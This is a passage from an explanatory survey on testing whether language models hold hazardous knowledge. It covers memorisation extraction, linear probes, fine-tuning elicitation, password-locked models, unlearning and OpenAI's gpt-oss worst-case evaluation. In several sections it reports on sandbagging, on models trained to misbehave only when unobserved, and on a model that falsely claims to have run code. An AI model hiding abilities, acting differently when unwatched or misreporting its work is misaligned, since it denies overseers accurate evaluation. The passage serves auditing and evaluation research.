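Research on memorised text has developed more exact measures of the same kind. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and measure how likely it is to produce the next 50 exactly. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-extractable if *n* attempts produce it at least once with probability *p* or more. In one example, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens but missed the next because the correct token was only the second most probable. Random sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so it would take about six attempts on average, or 14 for a 90% chance of success.

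Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from Pythia 2.8B's training data, while sampling could extract at most 9.04%. Hayes and colleagues checked for chance matches by testing emails the model had not seen. When they required a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts, the model produced 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of those from its training data. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the risk to ordinary users. With a required chance of 50%, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy figure. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate how many attempts an attacker can make and cap queries below that number.

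Other researchers have adopted the measure. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a toolkit for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the same approach on whole books, with copyright lawsuits in mind. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction covered 43.26% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with at least a 1% chance covered 90.89%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%. Such differences don't show in the average for the collection that contains these books, where the model had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages. A model could likewise have a low average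 score on a test of hazardous knowledge and still give a complete answer to one dangerous question.

A model will almost never produce a long exact passage that it wasn't trained on. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it. In a book published after the model's training, no passage had a chance as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Short facts are much harder to separate from guesses, since a model can easily guess a temperature or the name of a chemical. Exact wording is also the wrong thing to test for with most hazardous knowledge, because a paraphrased recipe works just as well. Hayes and colleagues define a version for near matches, but calculating it directly takes a lot of computation.

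Both groups calculate these chances from the model's token probabilities in a single pass through the text. This lets them measure chances far too small to observe by sampling. The calculation requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so an evaluator who sees only finished replies has to estimate the chances by sampling.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice question and an open-ended one can test the same fact but have different target relations. In the first, *x* is a question with four options and *y* is a letter. In the second, *x* is the question alone and *y* is any text that states the answer. A model may be able to recognise the correct answer among the options but almost never write it when given only the question.

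In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. When they instead asked the model whether each candidate answer was correct, one at a time, "Volvo Buses" got 98%, tied with "BMW Group".

They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. In this example, two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of writing it put three of the eight pairs in the right order, while asking the model to judge each answer put five in the right order. Judging also did better in all twelve of their combinations of model and type of fact. An evaluator who only asks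 open questions will therefore miss some knowledge that a different prompt brings out. An attacker might miss it too, but one who already has a list of candidate methods could use the model to choose among them.

Being able to check the answers also makes a large difference. Greedy decoding answered an average of 21.2% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions correctly across three models. Taking the most common of 1,000 sampled answers raised this only to 22.0%, but someone who could recognise a correct answer whenever one appeared would have reached 44.3%.

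Multiple-choice scores are easy to compute but also easy to misread. Evaluators usually treat lower accuracy on WMDP as a sign of stronger unlearning, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) does. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested an NPO-treated model that scored 26%, which by that standard indicates near-total forgetting. But when they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text answers were gibberish. They attribute this to overly aggressive unlearning. A low score can also hide too little unlearning, because a model can pick the wrong letter and still reveal hazardous information in its explanation.

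Nor is 25% always the right score to expect from a model that has forgotten the dangerous material. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions tested nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. If a model keeps its original 58% accuracy on those 20 and guesses the other 108, it scores

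(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%.

*SHRED* (2026) raises a related problem with the documents that researchers use for unlearning. Those documents contained at least one of the longer words from the correct answer for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of these matches were coincidental. A method could remove everything the documents teach and still leave the model able to answer many of the questions.

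### Cheap tests and withheld knowledge

Behavioural tests have practical advantages over other methods. An outside evaluator can run them through a public interface, without access to the weights. They also resemble ordinary misuse, since most people who ask a model for dangerous help can only type prompts. When the control model fails and the answers are new to the extractor, a correct answer is strong evidence that the tested model has the knowledge. Single attempts take little compute, but repeated sampling can take a lot. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, or about 1.7 million per model, and used only models with seven to nine billion weights because of the compute required.

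A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A developer may have trained the model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret password, and prompting can also miss knowledge that nobody has hidden. For 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although a probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures put the chance of a correct answer below about 0.3% per attempt. Sampling more from the same prompt would be a slow way to find those answers, though a different prompt might work better.

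## Testing by reading activations: probing definitions

Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest tool for reading a model's activations, and found signs of the right answer to some questions that the model never answered correctly in 1,000 samples. The activations at any one layer and token are a list of numbers, 4,096 in many models with seven billion parameters. A linear probe multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

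To train a probe, an investigator runs the model on labeled examples, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. Gekhman and colleagues used questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each training question that the model had answered correctly, they paired the right answer with a wrong one that the model gave under more random sampling. They reasoned that a probe can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model's activations already differ between them. They trained a probe for every layer, kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions, and tested it on new facts.

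Under the working definition, a probe is an extractor that takes activations as input and may apply only a simple function to them. Its advice is the labelled examples. The probe can classify a proposed answer but can't generate one, so the target relation pairs each question and proposed answer with a label of right or wrong.

A probe's score on its training data is very weak evidence of what the model knows. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to 4,097 examples, barring unlucky coincidences in the data. WMDP has fewer questions than that.

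### How strong a probe may be

Even on new examples, a probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model had learned it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random category, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

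They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Hewitt and Liang therefore advise caution about results from powerful probes. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probing.

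Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that looked the least selective by this measure, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. Its explanation is that activations may help a probe learn random labels, for instance by making each word easy to identify. Control tasks also suit grammar better than facts. In grammar tasks, the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can reuse the labels it memorised. But a random label on one virology question doesn't help predict the label on the next, so any probe would score at chance on the control task, however powerful it was. For hazardous knowledge, it is more useful to keep the labels and change the model, as the margin does.

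Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the opposite advice, to use the best-performing probe available, however complex. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations contain, a weak probe just gives a worse estimate. The ideal method for a control task is a lookup table, but they saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

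But they then proved that the aim makes little sense. A model computes its activations from the input sentence, and no computation can add to the mutual information between the sentence and its grammar (the data-processing inequality). The model also loses none of this information if different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would only measure how much sentences reveal about their grammar, which is a property of the language rather than the model.

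The argument also applies to facts. The question "Which company makes the Volvo B58?" determines its answer without stating it, so a probe that contained an encyclopedia could supply the answer. That probe would do equally well on a control model whose activations only preserved the question, so its margin would be zero. This is the constant-program problem again, with the answers stored in the probe.

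Real probes can miss information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, another early language model, with fastText, which represents each word by the same numbers in every context. They found more information about grammatical categories in BERT for only five of eleven languages. For the other six, the estimated difference was slightly negative, which the theory rules out. Their probes had trouble extracting the information from BERT with the data available. They concluded that researchers should define how easy information is to extract, and left that to others. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) took one approach, measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy, much as Donoway and colleagues later did for fine-tuning. Pimentel and colleagues mentioned another approach in a footnote.

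### Information that a limited observer can use

The footnote refers to Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who define information relative to what an observer is able to compute. Let *Y* be the answer and *X* what the observer sees, such as a model's activations. The observer may use only functions from a fixed set *V*, for example all linear probes. Each function *f* gives a probability for every possible answer, either after seeing *X* or after seeing nothing (∅). The observer's remaining uncertainty is

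*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in *V* can achieve,

and the usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing *X*:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible function, *V*-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, it can be much lower, and computation can raise it.

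Suppose *a* and *b* are the results of two coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and *Y* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who sees both coins can work out *Y*, so their mutual information with *Y* is one bit. But a linear probe given both can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 1/2, so the V-information is zero. A weight on *a* that helps when *b* is 0 does equal harm when *b* is 1.

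Now suppose the model's next layer also computes the product *ab*. Since *Y* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, a linear probe can compute *Y* exactly from these three numbers, and the V-information rises to one bit. The mutual information stays at one bit because *a* and *b* already determine the product. Xu and colleagues make the same point with decryption, which adds no mutual information but makes a message usable.

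V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. In Schnorr's protocol, anyone can quickly compute the public value from the secret, but computing the secret from the public value is impractical when the numbers are large. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the secret therefore has a great deal of usable information about the public value, while the public value has almost none about the secret. Cryptographers need this distinction to say that a prover knows something that everyone else could, in principle, calculate from the public value.

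This makes V-information the closest published relative of an extractor-based definition for model weights. The set *V* limits what the extractor may compute, *X* sets its access level, *Y* is the target, and the observer's uncertainty before seeing *X* acts as a baseline. That baseline is a guess made without any model, whereas the margin uses a control model. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the margin by measuring only the usable information that a baseline lacks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes the procedure, which trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together, then compares their uncertainty. If an evaluator used a control model's activations as the baseline, the result would be something like a margin in bits.

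Another difference is that V-information uses the best function in *V* no matter how hard it is to find, whereas the working definition counts the search against the extractor's budget. Xu and colleagues prove that an investigator can estimate V-information from a sample, with an error bound that typically halves when the sample is four times as large.

The other difference concerns single facts. If *Y* is always the same temperature and *V* includes the function that always outputs that temperature, the observer starts with no uncertainty, so the V-information is zero for every model. V-information therefore never counts a constant program as knowledge in the weights, but it also can't detect knowledge of a single fact.

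### Facts a model scores correctly but does not say

Gekhman and colleagues' results are the best-known evidence that probes can find facts a model doesn't express. They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output probabilities. In the Volvo example, the probe ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, while asking the model to judge each answer gave the correct order for five. Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so this kind of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models.

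Turning the probe's signal into correct answers is harder. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if they had added the correct answer whenever the sample lacked it. An attacker can't do that without already having the answer, but someone with a list of plausible methods from elsewhere could use the probe to choose among them.

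Some knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal may still be visible in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, though only half of the conclusions were valid. A linear probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The score for "yes" was always higher, but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between yes and no therefore raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

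A shifted cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap, because they ranked answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Another of Villuri and colleagues' findings is harder to dismiss. When their models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The names of companies and spouses offer fewer such clues, but a text-only baseline is easy to run and worth including in any probing test.

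A control model can also make a probing result less impressive. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations generally did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models tended to fail on the same questions, and their success or failure matched on about 80% of the factual ones. On the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. These probes predicted success without identifying any answers, so they don't test Gekhman and colleagues' claim directly. But they suggest that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about one particular model until someone has trained the same kind of probe on another model's activations.

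### A probe on an edited model

The May 2026 study *Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows that a probe and a fine-tuning test can give conflicting results. An edit stopped the study's tiny test model (about 810,000 weights) from producing a planted secret, but a probe still separated the secret from other text with 100% accuracy. Retraining the model on the secret brought it back in one step, while training on related text left the secret's probability below 0.3%.

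The single step of retraining does not show that the probe was right and the secret had been there all along. The unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps by the same count, so a difference of one step means little. The study also reports no direct retraining of a model that had never learned the secret, so the single step could be fast learning.

The probe result is also weaker than its perfect score suggests. The probe only had to distinguish memorised text from other text, so it could recognise the secret but not supply it. The model also held only one secret, so the probe had only one memorised text to recognise, and the study describes the perfect score in such models as "saturated by construction".

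A version with nine secrets gives better evidence because the researchers tested the probe on secrets it had not trained on. They also used a control model of the same design that had never memorised any fixed text. They trained the model with the secrets to imitate this control until it, too, almost never produced the secrets. At its best layer, the probe scored 92.2% on the imitator and 66.1% on the control. The imitator behaved as if it had never memorised the secrets but still carried a trace of having done so, which gives an auditor good reason to doubt a claim of deletion. An attacker could use this trace to recover the secrets only if they already had a list of candidates to check.

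### Information that the model does not use

A probe can find information that does not affect the model's behaviour. In a small pretrained model, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* removed the component of one layer's activations that its probe relied on. The probe's advantage over a comparison test on paraphrases fell from 64 percentage points to 16 at that layer, but the model still recited the memorised texts, and the probability of each token fell by no more than about 11% on average. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found only a weak overlap between the features that a probe weighted most and those that most affected a model's true-or-false answers. Removing features in the overlap changed the answers much more often than removing features that only the probe used.

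*Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several fields think about representation, separates four properties that people often conflate when interpreting probing results. An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for some goal, its format may make it usable, and the system may actually use it. A successful linear probe shows that the state carries the information and, in one sense, that the format is usable. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures actual use by dividing the information in a model's output by the information in its activations. If the activations contain one bit about the answer and the output contains 0.2 bits, the model uses a fifth of the information.

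Whether information the model doesn't use counts as a false positive depends on the threat. If the concern is a model acting on its own, it matters whether the information affects the model's behaviour. This matters much less for misuse, because an attacker with the weights can attach the same probe and use the information directly. The more damaging error for misuse is crediting the model with information that came from the probe or the probe's training data. The network's design can also contribute to a positive result. When *Probe-Geometry Alignment* repeated its main test on a copy of the small model with random weights, the copy showed about three-fifths of the average effect, although its strongest results came in different layers.

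### Knowledge that the activations do not show

A probe may fail because it cannot detect the kind of pattern that encodes the answer. In the extreme case of the two coins, a linear probe recovers nothing about the answer even though the activations fully determine it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that any highly nonlinear encoding can have this effect, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. More powerful probes reduce this risk but need stricter controls, because they can learn more of the task themselves.

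A probe can also miss knowledge that the model shows in its output. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tested a probe that could recognise text a model had memorised during pretraining. After fine-tuning taught the same model to recite a new string almost perfectly, the probe classified that string no better than chance at nearly every layer. Facts learned in different ways may produce different activations, so a probe trained on harmless knowledge might miss hazardous knowledge that the model learned later.

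Evaluators should also treat probe scores far below chance as a warning that information remains. After one treatment aimed at the probe itself, a newly trained probe scored 0% on held-out texts. An auditor might report this as complete erasure, but reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct.

More training data or a better probe won't help if the relevant activations never occur. A model computes activations only for the prompts it receives, and any one reply leaves most of the abilities in its weights unused. If a developer has locked an ability behind a password, the model may still compute the answer when the password is missing, and a probe could then find it. But the model may also not compute the answer at all until it receives the password. When a probe finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether the answer was absent or the probe missed it. Trying more prompts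 widens the search, but a probing result still covers only the prompts, layers and probe functions that the evaluator tried.

Probing may still be among the most informative tests for some models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, whose developers had begun to exclude dangerous material. It found that attackers may nevertheless be able to recover harmful capabilities through probing as well as fine-tuning. These models don't converse, so they can't refuse a request or state what they know, and an evaluator who inspected only their ordinary outputs could easily miss what the activations contain.

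## Testing by fine-tuning: how much elicitation effort is enough

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can reach knowledge that appears in neither the model's outputs nor its activations for any prompt the evaluator has tried. The evaluator can also still prompt or probe the model afterwards. For both reasons, fine-tuning is the strongest extractor in common use. But with enough data, it also teaches the model the knowledge the evaluator is looking for, so the result depends heavily on how much fine-tuning the test allows.

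### Success as a function of budget

A single score after fine-tuning reveals little. It is more informative to test a model at several budgets, draw a curve, and do the same with a control model. If *s*(*b*) is the success rate of the model under test after fine-tuning with budget *b*, and *s*₀(*b*) is the control's, the gap between the curves is

*g*(*b*) = *s*(*b*) − *s*₀(*b*).

At each budget, this is the margin from the working definition. The following scores on a four-option test are invented:

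| Documents used for fine-tuning | Model under test | Control model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 27% | 1 point |
| 10 | 45% | 28% | 17 points |
| 50 | 60% | 32% | 28 points |
| 200 | 64% | 40% | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 66% | 52% | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 68% | 66% | 2 points |

Suppose the required margin is 20 points. The gap between the two models exceeds that only at intermediate amounts of fine-tuning, when the model under test has recovered the knowledge it had and the control is still learning it. An evaluator who only prompted the models, or only tested them after fine-tuning on 10,000 documents, would not find a large enough gap.

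The small gap at the end doesn't overturn the verdict. The working definition asks whether some extractor within the budget reaches the margin, and an evaluator with 10,000 documents is free to use only 50. The verdict therefore depends on the largest gap at any budget up to the limit. (Picking the largest of several noisy gaps tends to exaggerate it, so the evaluator should measure it again on new questions.)

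The curves also show how much the weights would save an attacker. The model under test reaches 60% after 50 documents, while the control needs between 1,000 and 10,000. If finding and checking a document costs $10, an attacker would spend $500 on documents for the model under test and more than $10,000 for the control. This saving may be more useful than the gap in points when deciding whether to publish weights, because it can be compared with attackers' budgets.

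The shape of the learning curve is also evidence of whether fine-tuning taught the model the knowledge or elicited it. In one of Donoway and colleagues' simple models of teaching, a subject consists of separate concepts, each example covers one at random, and the learner can't do well until it has seen them all. With 100 concepts, that takes about 519 examples on average. A model that already has the knowledge needs only enough examples to learn what the task is, so its curve should rise almost at once. But a model with a good grounding in related science may also learn quickly, so an early rise still needs to be compared with a control.

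### Password-locked models

To test whether an extractor works, an evaluator needs a model known to have a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

They distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The reasonableness requirement limits the advice a prompt can contain, though it relies on judgement rather than a count of bits.

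Their definition deliberately excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, so it is narrower than the working definition. They use fine-tuning to look for abilities that a prompt could also have brought out, if the evaluator had known which prompt to use.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, each with about seven billion weights, to give good answers when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and compared the results with how well the original locked models performed when given the password.

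Four of their five tasks used pretrained models: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and explaining what was wrong with a program. The fifth was a toy task in which a tiny model applied a series of simple functions to four numbers.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a letter and is harder to memorise.

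The explanations of faulty programs improved quickly but stayed well below the level that the password unlocked. Training instead on demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought results very close to that level on every task. An outside evaluator wouldn't have such demonstrations, and might wrongly conclude that the lower score was the model's limit.

Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of the 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to bring out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is most serious for models that are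 better at a task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations in one area usually unlocked other areas too, even when each had its own password. Evaluators of hazardous knowledge might therefore be able to fine-tune a model on good answers about harmless topics and then test it on dangerous ones. But fine-tuning on a topic the lock didn't cover was not very effective, and an evaluator may not know what a lock covers.

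#### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this case with reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 graded answers. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty programs, but it worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

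Reinforcement learning can fail to recover an ability that a model hides completely, because the training needs some correct answers to build on. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce about six correct answers in its first 640 attempts. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 73% chance that all 32,000 answers will be wrong.

#### How realistic the locks are

Most of these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues used the toy task to compare models locked by fine-tuning with models trained from scratch in the locked state. Unlocking the models trained from scratch took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still a small number.

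They also acknowledge that the hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to recover, because the models had been trained to show them whenever the password appeared. An ability picked up incidentally during pretraining might be harder to bring out. They did not try to make the locks resist fine-tuning, though a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor might. Password-locked models are therefore best used to set a minimum standard. An extractor that can't unlock them is too weak to support a claim that a model lacks an ability, but one that can may still miss abilities hidden in other ways.

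### Larger models and harder locks

Later studies have tried similar tests on larger models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, in models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has ten times as many weights as the models in the 2024 study. Fine-tuning again brought out the hidden abilities. But the paper cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. The study also had only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such methods detect sandbagging.

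*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) starts with a model that gives wrong answers unless it receives a password. It then trains a second version whose activations also change when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability to answer correctly harder to recover.

Another approach is to limit how many weights fine-tuning may change. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, left out obvious dangers when giving advice. Each model had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their controls. But when the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the weights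 on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, the models that were hiding it picked it up faster than the controls did.

The fraction of weights trained matters for the same reason as the number of documents in the invented example. With too few trainable weights, neither model learns the behaviour, and with too many, both do. Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a downloadable model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the available weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model.

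These results concern tendencies, though, and every model in the study was capable of the behaviour, so an evaluator would have to check separately whether the method works for hazardous knowledge. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

### Models that never saw the material

The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues come closest to providing a pair of cost curves for hazardous knowledge. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a filter first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, in some cases after a classifier had also checked them. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% as much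 computation as training and had no apparent effect on general abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents related to dangerous biology, going through the set twice. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best protections added after pretraining. One of those protections was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous material.

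Fine-tuning on harmless text showed the difference more clearly. Training on Wikipedia articles about general subjects quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. These articles contain little of the specialist biology in the test, so the knowledge the circuit-broken models recovered was almost certainly already in their weights. A harmless run like this is useful to add to a fine-tuning test because it supplies so little advice.

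The attacks that the filtered models withstood were small in absolute terms. According to O'Brien and colleagues, each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100. They concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

They argue that the data may be a bigger obstacle than the computation, given how much WMDP cost to create. But that cost includes writing the test questions, and nobody knows how much worse a cheaper collection of documents would work. An evaluator should therefore report the costs of data and computation separately.

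O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models more resistant, but the documents often raised the models' scores on the biology test instead. False information shouldn't teach correct facts, so they suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Part of the improvement that such curves show after fine-tuning on real biology could have the same cause. An evaluator could estimate how much by fine-tuning another copy of the model on false documents of the same kind.

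The study covers only one size of model, with no training in conversation, and measures knowledge only through multiple-choice questions. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning the model and then giving it a passage containing the answer. Neither step alone defeated every defence, so testing extractors only one at a time can make a model look safer than it is.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

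Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI designed its test around a hypothetical attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes that this attacker has technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not the amount OpenAI spent.

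Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with access to a terminal. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

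The fine-tuned model scored lower than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by one point on the remaining test. In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges made no clear difference. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it scored zero in simulated networks unless it received hints. Three other methods added no more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, rather than from a lack of cybersecurity knowledge.

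Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They consider that many attempts feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but risky for someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

OpenAI rates a model as "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that would enable them to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field, even after this fine-tuning.

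#### What the comparison measured

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models, including DeepSeek R1-0528, but did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. In the working definition's terms, gpt-oss had a large budget and the controls had almost none. This difference exaggerates the advantage of gpt-oss, so the comparison was a cautious test of whether publishing the model would add much to what attackers already had. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before its extra training.

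But the other models may contain the same hazardous knowledge. If gpt-oss differs little from them, publishing it adds little, but its weights may still contain the knowledge. If every developer compares a new model only with the last one, a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk.

Their results on filtering also differ from those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the effect of filtering may depend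 on how developers do it. This matters for choosing a control model, because a model trained on half as much biology text may still have nearly as much knowledge of the subject.

Even this test was not the worst possible case, because Wallace and colleagues used relatively small training sets and simple tools. They note that further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might have produced larger gains.

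### A theorem about the cost of relearning

All these measures of fine-tuning effort come from experiments. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a model's activations how quickly fine-tuning would reverse unlearning.

When a model processes many hazardous texts, its activations at a given layer vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis ranks these directions by variance. Xiao and colleagues found that common unlearning methods mostly change the activations along the few directions with the most variance. Fine-tuning on similar material then easily reverses those changes, often by more than 90%.

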